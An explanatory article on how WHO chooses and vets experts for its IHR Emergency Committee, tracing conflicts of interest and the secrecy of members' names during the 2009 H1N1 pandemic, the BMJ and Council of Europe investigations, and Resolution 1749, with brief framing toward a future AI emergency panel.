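# How experts are chosen for the WHO Emergency Committee: conflicts of interest, secrecy, and what they imply for an AI emergency panel

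## What the Emergency Committee is and how its members are chosen

The Emergency Committee is a group of outside experts who advise the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, on whether an outbreak is an international emergency. The people who know most about such a threat often work with companies that gain or lose from the response. For example, a virologist who understands a new influenza strain may also have tested a manufacturer's vaccine against it. A similar panel for artificial intelligence (AI) emergencies would have the same problem, because much of the expertise is within the companies that build the systems.

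### The treaty and the declaration

WHO has 194 member states, which elect its head, the Director-General, every five years. Its rules for health threats that cross borders are in the International Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty that binds 196 countries, according to WHO's public Q&A *Emergencies* (2019). In WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), a Review Committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg traced the regulations to the sanitary conventions of the 19th century. The 1969 version covered cholera, plague and yellow fever. Member states adopted its successor in 2005, and it took effect on 15 June 2007. It extends to previously unknown diseases and to chemical and radiological hazards. Because it has no closed list of diseases, someone has to judge whether an event is serious enough for an international alarm.

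The treaty defines a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as "an extraordinary event" that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Only the Director-General can declare one. He or she then issues temporary recommendations, for instance on surveillance or travel, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions* (Dolea, 2023), a presentation from the WHO unit that administers the treaty, lists ten events for which a Director-General had convened an Emergency Committee. Seven became PHEICs. The other three were the MERS coronavirus, yellow fever in 2016 and an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2018.

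### From the roster to the committee

Articles 47 to 49 of *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) contain the selection rules. This version applied to the events of 2009, and member states amended the treaty in 2024.

Under Article 47, the Director-General keeps a standing list of experts called the IHR roster. He or she fills part of it under WHO's general rules for advisers and may add experts proposed by intergovernmental or regional economic organisations. Each country that has joined the treaty can also request a place for one expert of its choice, and the Director-General must appoint that person. The article gives no grounds for refusal and requires the government only to report the candidate's qualifications and field. The treaty has 196 parties, so governments could fill 196 places this way, but the Director-General never has to call on these experts.

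WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees* set the general rules. The Director-General consults the national authorities before appointing anyone, looks first at technical ability and experience, and also seeks the widest international representation. Appointments last at most four years and are renewable. The Director-General can end one early if WHO's interests require it, but must then report to the Executive Board, one of WHO's governing bodies. Panel members receive travel costs and a daily allowance for meetings, but no pay. They therefore earn their living elsewhere, such as at a ministry, university, hospital or company, so outside ties are an issue from the start.

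When an event arises, the Director-General forms a committee for it under Article 48, choosing members from the roster and, where appropriate, from WHO's other expert panels. The two criteria are the expertise and experience that the session requires and "due regard to the principles of equitable geographical representation". For review committees, which examine how the treaty works, Article 50 also requires the Director-General to seek gender balance, a balance of developed and developing countries, and diversity of scientific opinion. Neither article mentions independence from industry.

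The treaty also does not fix the committee's size. In Dolea's lists, the polio committee had 11 members, the mpox committee 16 and the COVID-19 committee 18. Four of the polio members (Helen Rees, Rose Leke, John Mackenzie and Muhammad Salman) also sat on the COVID-19 committee. This overlap suggests that Directors-General draw on a smaller group than a worldwide roster would allow, although some repetition is natural because experience of earlier emergencies is a qualification.

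The Director-General can also appoint technical experts to advise the committee. Because these advisers may come from outside the roster and the panels, WHO distinguishes them from members. The COVID-19 committee had 12 advisers. The outside ties of both members and advisers could affect the committee's discussion, so a review of those ties has to cover both groups.

At least one member "should be an expert nominated by" the state where the outbreak occurs, a weaker requirement than the "shall" used in the rest of the article. Under the panel regulations, the nominee, like all members, serves only WHO and may not take instructions from any government. Still, the nominee's home country may lose trade and tourism if the committee advises a declaration. The drafters evidently thought the nominee's local knowledge justified accepting this tie. On the polio committee, Afghanistan and Pakistan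 each had a national among the members, and both governments also attended every meeting.

### Meetings, advice and decision

Article 12 requires the Director-General to consult the affected state about the preliminary finding before declaring a PHEIC. If the two agree that a PHEIC exists, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee for its views on temporary recommendations. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General follows the committee procedure to decide whether one exists. On a literal reading, the committee need not always advise on the declaration. However, the Review Committee described the Emergency Committee's advice as a precondition of every PHEIC, and Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider that advice, along with information from the state, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and to international traffic.

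Article 49 sets out the meeting procedure. The Director-General chooses which experts to convene and supplies the agenda, the information on the event and any temporary recommendation he or she proposes. The committee elects its own chair. The affected state may present its case but cannot ask for a postponement to do so. After the meeting, the committee sends a brief summary report to the Director-General, who makes "the final determination on these matters" and communicates it to the member states with the committee's views. The committee may meet by telephone or video, and since COVID-19 it has met over Zoom.

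Under the panel regulations, members do not vote on scientific questions. Members who disagree can have their opinion and reasons recorded. Dolea reported that, in practice, the committee's report to the Director-General presents divergent views without naming who holds them.

The Director-General controls almost every step that shapes the Emergency Committee's advice, including picking the members and setting the questions, and then decides what to do with the answers. The committee cannot convene itself. Mackenzie, who chaired the 2009 committee, told the Review Committee that the Emergency Committee "did not exist outside meetings" and could give its views only when asked.

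The 2022 mpox outbreak showed that the Director-General can declare a PHEIC without the committee's agreement. In June the committee advised against a declaration, and the Director-General concurred. When it met again on 21 July, it could not reach consensus, and the Director-General declared the emergency on his own judgement. In the polio and COVID-19 cases, which Dolea also recounted, the Director-General followed the committee's advice, including its advice of 23 January 2020 that the new coronavirus did not yet constitute a PHEIC. An expert with a conflict of interest therefore cannot cause a declaration alone. But committee members have a good deal of influence when the Director-General usually accepts their advice, so their outside ties remain a concern even though they do not make the decision.

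### Interests, conflicts and recusal

Articles 47 to 49 do not address conflicts of interest, but the panel regulations require members of WHO panels and committees to disclose any circumstances that could give rise to one. The working definitions are in WHO's *Guidelines for Declaration of Interests (WHO Experts)*. The guidelines are undated, but WHO lists one annex, *Annex C* (2014), under September 2014, so their wording probably dates from after the 2009 pandemic.

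An interest is a tie, usually financial, between an expert and someone whom the advice could affect. It becomes a conflict of interest when it could affect the expert's objectivity, or when others could reasonably think it could. For example, an epidemiologist who owns shares in a vaccine company has a conflict on a committee about an outbreak that the company's vaccine could stop, even if she would have given the same advice without the shares. The shares would hardly matter on a committee about a chemical spill. Showing that an expert had a conflict therefore does not show that the expert's advice was biased.

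A personal interest benefits the expert directly, as when the maker of an antiviral drug pays a virologist a consulting fee. An institutional interest, which WHO calls "non-personal", benefits the expert's employer, as when the same company pays the virologist's university for a drug trial and none of the money reaches her. WHO asks about both. For institutional interests, its staff also consider the expert's position in the department, since a head of department may depend on a grant that matters little to a junior colleague. WHO counts interests from the previous four years as current, includes those of a spouse or children, and describes consulting fees above 5,000 US dollars a year from a single company as "significant".

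Opinions are harder to classify. WHO invites experts because they have views, and the guidelines do not treat a view as a conflict in itself. But the head of a professional society that has repeatedly taken a fixed public position on the question under review might be expected to defend that position, and WHO may have to manage that as an interest.

Experts report all this on a form called the declaration of interests. Under WHO's guidance, an expert who reports a consultancy gives the company's name, the period, the subject and the income, so an entry might read "Company X, March to May, design of a diagnostic test, 4,000 dollars". Experts complete the form before they join a panel or roster and again before each meeting, because which interests are relevant depends on the event. WHO bars anyone who refuses to complete the form.

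Experts who declare an interest are not automatically excluded. Staff of the WHO unit that runs the meeting assess the form and can consult WHO's ethics office when in doubt. They weigh the size and nature of the interest against the available safeguards, and consider whether other experts have the same knowledge and are available. When the expertise is scarcer, the case for keeping an expert with a conflict is stronger. The staff who make this assessment also need the meeting to happen.

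They can respond to an interest in three ways. If it is minor, they can let the expert take part but disclose the interest to the other participants and in the meeting's report. If it is more serious, they can use what WHO calls partial exclusion, or recusal in the usual sense. For example, a member who holds a patent on a diagnostic test would leave while the committee discusses testing and return for the discussion of travel. If that is not enough, they can exclude the expert from the whole meeting. As a guide, WHO suggests that disclosure alone is inadequate if a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" might conclude that the interest had tainted the proceedings.

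Recusal works well when a meeting covers many separate items. An Emergency Committee often faces one large question, whether the event is a PHEIC, and a member who must stay out of that discussion has little left to contribute. In practice, a member with a conflict will often have to either disclose it and take part or be excluded entirely, so selecting the right members at the start matters more than any later remedy.

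### Names, interests and deliberations

An organisation that convenes experts can keep their names, their interests, or their discussions secret. The reasons and rules for each kind of secrecy differ, but people arguing about secrecy at WHO easily confuse them.

Keeping members' names secret is supposed to protect them from lobbying by companies and governments. Articles 48 and 49 neither require nor forbid this secrecy. Article 47 requires the Director-General to inform governments periodically who is on the roster, but the roster doesn't show which of the listed experts are advising on a particular outbreak. WHO kept the committee members' names confidential until the 2009 emergency ended. By December 2019, it was publishing the names and job titles of members and advisers, along with information that might indicate a conflict of interest.

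The usual reason for keeping experts' declared interests secret is to protect their privacy. WHO's guidelines treat the completed form as a confidential working document but allow WHO to publish a summary of what is relevant. The summary may show that a member had a "significant shareholding" in a named company without giving the number of shares or the rest of the form's contents.

The rules protect deliberations most strongly. Under the panel regulations, expert committees normally meet in private, and a committee can open a meeting to the public only if it expressly decides to and the Director-General fully agrees. The purpose is to let experts speak candidly. An expert may be readier to doubt a government's case numbers, or to change position during the meeting, if nobody will quote the remark. Publishing the advice and the reasons for it doesn't undermine this candour, since neither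 reveals who argued for what.

WHO can publish members' names and interests and still keep the committee's discussions private. Withholding the names, however, makes any disclosure of interests less useful. If WHO announces that an unnamed member has consulted for a vaccine manufacturer, outsiders cannot check whether the member left anything out. If WHO publishes the names but withholds the declarations, a journalist can at least search company reports, patents and the funding statements in the members' scientific papers.

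## 2009: a committee whose members were not named

The rules for choosing an Emergency Committee had been in force for less than two years when WHO first used them, for a new strain of influenza. Mexico had outbreaks of flu-like illness in February and March 2009. At the end of March, two children in southern California fell ill with an influenza A virus that local doctors could not match to a known subtype. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the Mexican patients and the Californian children had the same virus, an H1N1 strain that had apparently come from pigs. The next day, Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most unconfirmed, and 59 deaths, according to WHO's Review Committee. Mexican experts were also worried because the virus was making young, previously healthy people severely ill.

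### Assembling the committee

On 24 April, Director-General Margaret Chan, her staff and Mexican health officials agreed by teleconference that the outbreak might be a PHEIC. WHO began picking committee members from the IHR roster, and the committee met the next afternoon. The Review Committee commended WHO for convening it within 48 hours of activating the treaty's procedures. This speed left WHO only about a day to choose and invite the members and consider their outside ties.

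WHO looked for experts in influenza and other acute respiratory illnesses, virology, epidemiology, laboratory practice, modelling, infection control, vaccines, antiviral drugs and drug resistance. It also wanted people who knew airports, ports, aviation and shipping, since the committee would advise on travel. It tried to balance men and women, and developed and developing countries. The committee had 15 members and one adviser.

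The Review Committee thought a wider range of expertise might have been useful. Its list for an influenza pandemic included veterinary science, risk communication and systematic review methods, none of which WHO had sought. Expertise in systematic reviews also matters for independence, because a specialist can judge a vaccine trial without having run one for a manufacturer, whereas many vaccine researchers have worked with the companies.

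### How the meetings worked

The committee never met in person. WHO's web page *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists nine meetings between April 2009 and August 2010. Eight were teleconferences, and members held the other by e-mail in September 2009.

Before each meeting, WHO e-mailed the members an agenda, background papers and the questions on which Chan wanted advice. Officials from affected countries opened the call with the latest news, and WHO staff described the global situation. The chair, John Mackenzie, an Australian professor of tropical infectious diseases, led the discussion, generally calling on members in alphabetical order. The committee decided on its advice by consensus. Members also discussed a draft of Chan's public statement, which WHO circulated for final approval shortly after the call. WHO then posted the statement, first on a secure site for governments and later on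 its public website.

At its first meeting, on 25 April, the committee considered whether the outbreak was a PHEIC and whether WHO should raise its pandemic alert level, then at Phase 3. The phases came from WHO's pandemic preparedness guidance, not the treaty, and WHO posted a revised edition the same day. Officials from Mexico and the United States reported that the virus was new and was spreading between people well enough to cause outbreaks instead of isolated cases. The members asked how severe the illness was, where it was occurring, how easily it spread and what the two countries were doing to control it. They agreed that a PHEIC was under way but wanted more information before advising a move to Phase 4. Chan declared the PHEIC that day and asked all countries to watch for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness and severe pneumonia.

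Two days later, with new confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom, the committee advised moving to Phase 4. It said that containment was no longer possible and that closing borders would not work. It also said that manufacturers should keep making seasonal influenza vaccine while WHO supported the development of a vaccine against the new virus. So within three days of its formation, the committee was giving advice relevant to vaccine companies' business.

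### The call of 29 April

By 29 April there were 148 confirmed cases in nine countries, and an infant in Texas had become the first person to die of the virus outside Mexico. The full committee had been scheduled to meet, but Chan instead held a teleconference with only Mackenzie, the vice-chair and the rapporteur, who reported on the committee's discussions. They agreed that the outbreak had technically reached Phase 5, because the virus was spreading between people in two countries of the same WHO region. They also agreed that Chan should announce the change only after WHO had informed the whole committee. She announced it that evening.

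Accounts differ on what the other 12 members contributed. Mara (2010) wrote in *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response*, a report for the news service Intellectual Property Watch, that the full committee had agreed electronically before the change. The Review Committee, which had access to WHO's internal documents, wrote only that the members were to be informed. It criticised WHO for consulting only some members of the committee at a critical point instead of inviting everyone's input.

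Both accounts may be right, since the members could have agreed by e-mail to something the three officers had already settled. But that would be weaker consultation than a meeting, because a member with doubts would have had to reopen the question alone, without hearing whether anyone else shared them. The outcome of a meeting would probably have been the same, as the spread in Mexico and the United States was hardly in dispute. Still, the Review Committee recommended that WHO invite all members to all of an Emergency Committee's major deliberations.

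The change of phase immediately prompted WHO to start sending about three million treatment courses of the antiviral drug oseltamivir to Mexico and 71 low-income countries. The manufacturer, Roche, had been storing the drugs for WHO.

### Phase 6 and the vaccine contracts

Phase 6 meant that a pandemic was under way. The test was whether the virus was established in at least two WHO regions. Keiji Fukuda, the senior WHO official for health security, told reporters on 9 June that a move to Phase 6 would not mean that people were becoming more seriously ill. By then 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases.

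Several governments did not want the declaration. Mackenzie later told the Review Committee that at the World Health Assembly in May, countries had made "quite an impassioned plea" for WHO to wait for good evidence of sustained transmission elsewhere. The committee met on 5 June, and Mara reported that it did not think it had enough information to go further.

The committee met again on 11 June, this time with information from Mexico, the United States, Canada, Spain, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. It saw sustained transmission in at least two WHO regions and possibly three. The members unanimously advised Phase 6, and Chan declared the pandemic that evening. She described it as moderate in severity and said the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully.

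The declaration mattered commercially because some governments had signed advance-purchase agreements with vaccine manufacturers, arranging before a pandemic to buy vaccine once one began. According to the Review Committee, declaring Phase 6 would trigger some of these agreements. *WHO Lashes Out As Council Of Europe Preps Hearing On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010) makes the broader claim that the declaration automatically set contracts for vaccine production in motion. The Review Committee's wording is safer, since governments could also order vaccine without such a trigger. Where a contract did depend on Phase 6, the Emergency Committee's advice on how far a virus had spread could lead to a large sale, even if the virus was mild, because severity was not part of the test.

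The contracts also affected who got the vaccine. In May and June 2009, WHO asked manufacturers to reserve a tenth of their output for United Nations agencies. Many could offer little because they had already committed their production to high-income countries. Chan and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, met manufacturers on 19 May to press for fairer distribution, and GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi Pasteur pledged 150 million doses for developing countries. WHO therefore had a public-health reason to talk to the companies in the weeks when it was considering Phase 6.

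The Emergency Committee's mandate did not cover whether companies should produce a vaccine against the new virus, or when they should stop making the seasonal one, which was up to the manufacturers and their major customers. But its advice had consequences beyond that mandate. Some members told the Review Committee that they had been asked for epidemiological conclusions with political and financial ramifications, and suggested separate groups of scientific and policy advisers for future emergencies. The scientists would then not advise on vaccine policy, but their finding on spread would still trigger any contract tied to it.

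The dates count against critics' later accusation that WHO hurried to Phase 6 for the industry's benefit. WHO stayed at Phase 5 for six weeks while governments asked for delay, and the committee held back on 5 June. Eight of the 15 members and the adviser later answered questions from the Review Committee by e-mail. Some thought the declaration had come too late, none thought it premature, and none had noticed any pressure from third parties. They were recalling and defending their own work, and nearly half the members did not reply, but the answers fit the sequence of meetings.

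### What WHO kept secret

The public could read Chan's statements, the phase changes and the recommendations, but not the names of the people who had advised her, apart from Mackenzie's. "My name was the only one known outside the committee," he told the Review Committee in April 2010, as Mara reported. He added that nobody from the pharmaceutical industry had approached him.

The members had to keep the proceedings confidential and could not pass on any documents they received. Instructions sent with the letters of invitation repeated WHO's general rules on private meetings and independence from governments. Some members declared ties to industry. The public could not see these interests, but WHO later said that it had disclosed them to the rest of the committee at the time.

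WHO withheld the names to protect members from outside pressure, and Mackenzie said this was partly meant to prevent conflicts of interest. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to make new approaches to members, but it doesn't address a consultancy a member already has.

WHO also normally kept the names of an expert committee's members secret until the consultation ended, often after a single day. For instance, when it formally issued guidelines on antiviral treatment during the pandemic in August 2009, it included the members, affiliations and declared interests of the separate panel that wrote them. The Emergency Committee did not finish its work until 10 August 2010, so the same practice kept its members' names secret for more than 15 months, while its advice was in the news.

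### Criticism from July 2009 and WHO's first replies

Media criticism of WHO's response began in July 2009. One charge was that WHO had quietly changed its definition of a pandemic. A page on its website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and on 4 May staff edited the page without notice or explanation. The Review Committee found that the old wording described a possible pandemic of H5N1, a far deadlier bird flu, and that the official definition had always depended only on spread. It thought the staff were trying to make the page more accurate, but that the unmarked edit made people suspect a deliberate change. The timing added to the suspicion, because the edit came five weeks before a pandemic declaration that could trigger vaccine contracts.

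The other charge was that WHO had moved to Phase 6 faster than necessary in order to help the pharmaceutical industry. As an example, the Review Committee cited *Der Spiegel*'s 21 July interview with the epidemiologist Tom Jefferson, headlined "A whole industry is waiting for a pandemic". From October to December, the media made further allegations about conflicts of interest among the Emergency Committee's members and asked WHO to publish its declaration of interests form.

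WHO first replied to the charge about industry on 3 December 2009, almost five months after critics raised it. The reply was a briefing note on its website about how it uses advisory bodies and tries to guard against conflicts of interest.

Staffing caused part of the delay. At the peak in May, more than 45 communications officers answered enquiries around the clock at WHO headquarters. WHO disbanded this team in mid-June, just after declaring Phase 6, and kept three full-time officers, later increased to six. It also stopped its routine press conferences on the pandemic. The post of Director of Communications was vacant when the pandemic began. Senior communications staff told the Review Committee that answering every accusation would have been a poor use of limited resources. The Review Committee accepted that some accusations were plainly unfounded, but said others had come from standard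 news sources and WHO should have answered them openly and early.

WHO's next replies were firmer. Fukuda denied improper industry influence at a press conference on 14 January 2010, and a WHO statement dated 22 January called the description of the pandemic as fake "wrong and irresponsible". According to Mara, the statement cited the virus's novelty, its geographical spread and evidence from Mexico that it could cause severe disease and death. Gregory Hartl, a WHO spokesman, told her that illness and death rates had never been part of the definition of a pandemic, although a footnote mentioning severity in earlier assessments had changed between the 2005 and 2009 guidance.

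The statement said that WHO's advisers signed declarations of interests, but the public had seen neither the declarations nor the advisers' names. The Parliamentary Assembly was already preparing a public hearing on the allegations for 26 January.

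## 2010: the investigations and the release of the names

Two outside investigations reported in the first week of June 2010. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), made up of national parliamentarians from 47 countries, ran the first, which included the hearing of 26 January. Deborah Cohen, features editor of the medical journal BMJ, and Philip Carter of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London ran the second. WHO refused to tell either team who sat on the Emergency Committee, so most of the journalists' evidence concerned an earlier group, the scientists who wrote WHO's 2004 guidance on influenza drugs and vaccines. Arnold Monto, an epidemiologist at the University of Michigan, belonged to both groups, which makes them easy to confuse.

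### The authors of the 2004 guidance

Cohen and Carter (2010), in *Conflicts of interest*, compared the names on WHO's planning documents with marketing material from Roche, which makes the antiviral oseltamivir. They also checked the names against funding statements in the scientists' journal papers. They then e-mailed the scientists about the payments, requested records from the European drug regulator under freedom of information law, and asked WHO for the experts' declarations of interests.

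The 2004 guidance grew out of a WHO meeting in Geneva in October 2002. Representatives of Roche and the vaccine manufacturer Aventis Pasteur attended, as did three scientists who had lent their names to Roche's marketing of oseltamivir. One of the three, Fred Hayden of the University of Virginia, wrote the annex on antivirals. He advised countries to consider how they would secure a supply, and said that those planning to use the drugs would have to stockpile them in advance. Hayden confirmed to the journalists that Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy when he wrote the annex and when WHO published it. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which makes the rival drug zanamivir, had paid him until 2002.

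Monto wrote the annex on vaccines. Between 2000 and 2004 he declared fees and research support from Roche and GSK, and research funding from ViroPharma. Karl Nicholson of the University of Leicester wrote the annex "Pandemic Influenza". He had declared travel money and fees from Roche and GSK, and earlier consultancy fees from three vaccine companies. He said his financial ties to Roche had ended in 2001. Hayden had the most direct conflict of the three, because he advised governments on stockpiling a class of drugs while the maker of the leading one was paying him.

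Monto and Nicholson had disclosed their ties in journals, and Hayden said that participants had filled in declaration forms for the 2002 meeting. But WHO published the guidance without disclosing any of these ties. Under its own rules, issued in 2003, people with a conflict were supposed to stay out of the work it affected. WHO would not tell Cohen and Carter whether it had applied those rules to the three authors, and Chan's office turned down their request for the declaration forms.

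In CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010), Steven Miles, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, explained why disclosure in journals wasn't enough. Many of the journals charge for access, so a health official in Thailand or Nepal who used the WHO guidance might never see the authors' declarations. Such officials also depended most on WHO's judgement, because their countries often could not evaluate the evidence themselves.

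Cohen and Carter found a less visible tie in WHO's first pandemic plan, from 1999, which WHO had prepared with the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza. The group's members were academics and public health scientists, but Roche and other influenza drug manufacturers provided all of its funding. A reader who saw the group's name in the small print would probably have taken it for an independent scientific society. Two of the six people who wrote the plan had taken part in Roche-sponsored events the year before, and one of the two worked for WHO.

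It is harder to show that the payments changed the advice. Michael Osterholm, who directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News, said the journalists had no evidence that any of the scientists had acted improperly. But they had evidence that the case for the drugs was weaker than governments might have supposed. Hayden was a main author of a 2003 Roche-sponsored study that reported that oseltamivir reduced hospital admissions by 60%. The Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, was later unable to verify this figure. Pekka Kurki, one of two officials who led the European assessment of oseltamivir, told Cohen and Carter that its effects were "clear but not very impressive" and that the trials had not demonstrated an effect on serious complications.

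However, experts could favour antivirals for reasons other than fees. Michael Elashoff, who reviewed zanamivir as a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, said that the agency's advisers voted 13 to 4 against the drug in 1999 and that its managers approved it anyway. He said the managers would feel better with something on the market in case of a pandemic. Hayden may have reasoned the same way, and an outsider could not separate that motive from the influence of Roche's fees. Publishing the fees in the guidance would not have revealed his motive, but it would have given governments a reason to seek a second opinion before spending heavily on stockpiles.

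### What the journalists learned about the Emergency Committee

Cohen and Carter had much less information about the 2009 committee. They had a copy of the IHR roster, which listed about 160 experts, and they e-mailed the 15 or so who specialised in influenza to ask whether they were members. Members had signed confidentiality agreements, so they could not confirm it. Five people said no. Maria Zambon of the UK's Health Protection Agency replied only that she had various advisory roles at WHO, and the list published in August showed that she was on the committee.

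The journalists confirmed three of the committee's members: Monto, John Wood and Masato Tashiro. Monto's biography on a professional society's website mentioned the committee. According to GSK's published figures, it paid him 3,000 dollars in speaker's fees between the second and last quarters of 2009, a period that overlaps with the committee's work. Wood had no personal interest, but his institute, the UK's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, tests vaccines for safety and potency and has to work closely with manufacturers. Tashiro, a Japanese government virologist, said that as a government official he could not have any conflict of interest involving private companies.

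Cohen and Carter asked whether vaccine companies had supporters on the Emergency Committee who pressed WHO to declare a pandemic. Their only evidence about money and the committee was three names and one small payment, which was not enough to answer the question.

Their argument against the secrecy was stronger. WHO said it was protecting the members from outside influence, yet it published the names and summarised interests of its main vaccine advisers, the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization. If advisers needed anonymity to stay independent, the vaccine group lacked that protection. David Salisbury, who chaired the group during the pandemic, thought that WHO should conceal its advisers only when publicity might endanger them, for instance in discussions of bioterrorism. He said that journalists had subjected his group to "unfair personal abuse", but he still thought that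 the source of such important advice should be public.

### Whether experts with ties should take part

Three of the people Cohen and Carter interviewed disagreed about how to treat experts with industry ties. Nicholson warned against excluding them from the discussion. He said that companies and individuals with conflicts hold some of the most relevant information, and that WHO could miss new findings without them. Osterholm made a similar point about antivirals to CIDRAP News, saying that so few researchers had worked on influenza treatment that removing those with company ties would "exclude the universe of expertise".

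Barbara Mintzes, who studied drug promotion at the University of British Columbia, wanted WHO to consult these experts but keep them off any committee that makes decisions. She called this separation a "firewall". She thought marketing a drug, for example as a paid speaker, was a different kind of conflict from running a company-funded trial. But for large public health decisions such as stockpiling, she preferred members with no financial ties at all, not even current trial funding.

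Harvey Fineberg, the chair of WHO's Review Committee, was also president of the US Institute of Medicine, which had recently reviewed its own rules on conflicts of interest. Citing the institute's policy, he said that disclosure may be enough for a journal article but is not enough for someone whose expert judgement will influence policy. A journal reader can discount an author's claims or look for other studies, but a government that receives a committee's agreed advice cannot remove one member's contribution from it.

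Mintzes's proposal answers much of Nicholson's objection, because the committee would still hear what the experts with ties know. But it works only if the remaining members understand the subject well enough to question those experts. Otherwise the experts would in effect still decide from outside the committee. It is also unclear how the proposal applies to an Emergency Committee, which only advises the Director-General. WHO could argue that all the committee's members are already consultants rather than decision-makers. But the Director-General usually accepts the committee's advice, so the separation would have to come earlier, between the experts who brief the committee and the members who agree on its advice.

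WHO claimed it already did something like this. Its senior officers told the Parliamentary Assembly's investigator that an expert with a conflict could join the general exchange of views but not make recommendations. The rule's effect depends on which ties WHO counts as conflicts.

### WHO's reply

Chan replied within days, in a letter that the journal printed later that month as *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* (2010). "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision making," she wrote. She argued that clearly defined criteria about the virus and its spread had determined the phase changes, and that such criteria are hard to manipulate, whatever the motive. In February 2009, before anyone knew of the new virus, WHO had finished the plan that contained these criteria. She accepted that WHO needed stricter rules for dealing with industry, and said that it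 would release the members' names when the committee finished its work.

The argument about criteria is good for Phase 6, which depended only on geographical spread, but weaker for the advice on vaccine production and travel, which had no comparable test. Chan's denial also covers only her own motives, while the journalists had asked about her advisers.

WHO gave a fuller answer on 10 June in *The international response to the influenza pandemic* (2010). It expressed regret for publishing the 2004 guidance without a summary of the authors' interests, and admitted that it had been "inconsistent" in publishing such summaries. Weeks earlier, it had told the Parliamentary Assembly in writing that information on experts' disclosed interests was generally available to the public.

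In the statement, WHO also explained why it had kept the members' names secret. It had debated whether to publish them when it formed the committee. The 2003 SARS outbreak had shown how much economic damage a health emergency can do, so WHO expected companies and governments to lobby the members. It kept to its usual practice of naming experts afterwards, which the members welcomed. WHO now recognised that the secrecy had "fostered suspicion" of commercial influence. It said it was reviewing the procedure for future committees, but it kept the names secret for two more months, until the pandemic ended.

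### The Parliamentary Assembly's inquiry

The Parliamentary Assembly's inquiry began with a motion titled "Faked pandemics – a threat for health", which Wolfgang Wodarg, a German physician and outgoing member of the Assembly, tabled in December 2009. The Assembly's health committee appointed Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP, to investigate. It heard from WHO officials, vaccine manufacturers and critics at hearings in January and March 2010. Flynn visited WHO in Geneva in April and sent it 23 written questions. On 4 June, the BMJ's editor, Fiona Godlee, presented the journalists' findings to the committee, which approved Flynn's report the same day.

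In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) concluded that the response had distorted health priorities, wasted "huge sums of public money" and frightened Europeans without justification. His clearest example of waste was France, which ordered 94 million vaccine doses and cancelled 50 million, but had vaccinated only 5.7 million people by March 2010. The final bill was 365 million euros, and 25 million doses were due to expire at the end of the year.

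Poland, by contrast, bought no large quantity of vaccine. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, told the March hearing that manufacturers had asked for up to two or three times the price of seasonal vaccine and wanted the government to take full responsibility for side effects. She refused those terms. Both countries had heard the same WHO declaration, so the difference shows how much spending depended on national decisions and contracts. Even if a biased Emergency Committee had prompted governments to buy vaccine, each government would still have decided how much to buy.

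Flynn had little evidence of industry influence. He treated whether companies had directly influenced WHO's decisions as a central question, and pointed to the vaccine contracts and the companies' profits as reasons for suspicion. But he acknowledged that research on the members' ties depended entirely on investigative journalism, because WHO would not release the names and declarations. He relied on the BMJ's reporting, and Cohen and Carter in turn quoted his conclusions, so the two investigations do not independently confirm each other.

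Flynn also said that WHO had overestimated the danger of the virus. WHO answered that laboratories had confirmed more than 18,000 deaths by 7 May 2010, that a fuller estimate would take one or two years, and that most of the recorded deaths were among younger people. Even if Flynn was right, an overestimate would not be evidence of bias, since experts without company ties can also misjudge a new virus. He also criticised when WHO changed its description of a pandemic, though he allowed that WHO might not have meant the change to speed up the declaration.

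WHO told Flynn it was withholding the names to protect the experts' privacy and to shield them from outside pressure. He replied that the right of 800 million Europeans to full information should outweigh the privacy of a few experts. This answers the argument about privacy but not the one about pressure, because the public also benefits if nobody can lobby the members. WHO's vaccine group, whose members' names and interests are published, is a better reply to the concern about lobbying.

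Both investigations also noticed that John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, sat on the Review Committee that would judge the Emergency Committee's work. Cohen and Carter counted 13 people from the IHR roster among the 29 reviewers. In July, Mara (2010) reported in *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* that Mackenzie and Tony Evans had withdrawn from the review because others might doubt its independence if they stayed. Evans, an aviation medicine specialist, was also on the Emergency Committee. Outsiders had spotted Mackenzie's double role because WHO had published his name, but they could not have checked Evans's until August.

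### Resolution 1749

The Parliamentary Assembly debated Flynn's report on 24 June and adopted Resolution 1749, published as PACE's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010). The Assembly repeated his main criticisms and said it "seriously regrets" that WHO had not published the names and declarations of the Emergency Committee's members. It warned that secrecy could reduce public trust in health advice before a more dangerous pandemic.

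PACE's *Vote on Resolution* records 60 votes in favour, one against and one abstention. CIDRAP News' *Council of Europe affirms critique of WHO's pandemic response* (2010) gives the same count and adds that the opponent and the abstainer were both French. PACE's *Vote on Recommendation* records a separate vote of 62 to one, with one abstention, on a companion text that asked the member governments to work towards a code of good governance in public health. Only about a fifth of the Assembly's 318 members voted on the resolution.

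Paragraph 6.3 contains the demands on expert advice. The Assembly asked health authorities, and WHO in particular, to revise their guidelines on working with the private sector so that:

- they consider a wide range of opinion, including dissenting experts and non-governmental organisations;
- they publish experts' declarations of interests "without exception";
- outside organisations that work with them disclose their links to influential experts who may have conflicts;
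- they exclude everyone with a conflict of interest from "sensitive decision-making processes".

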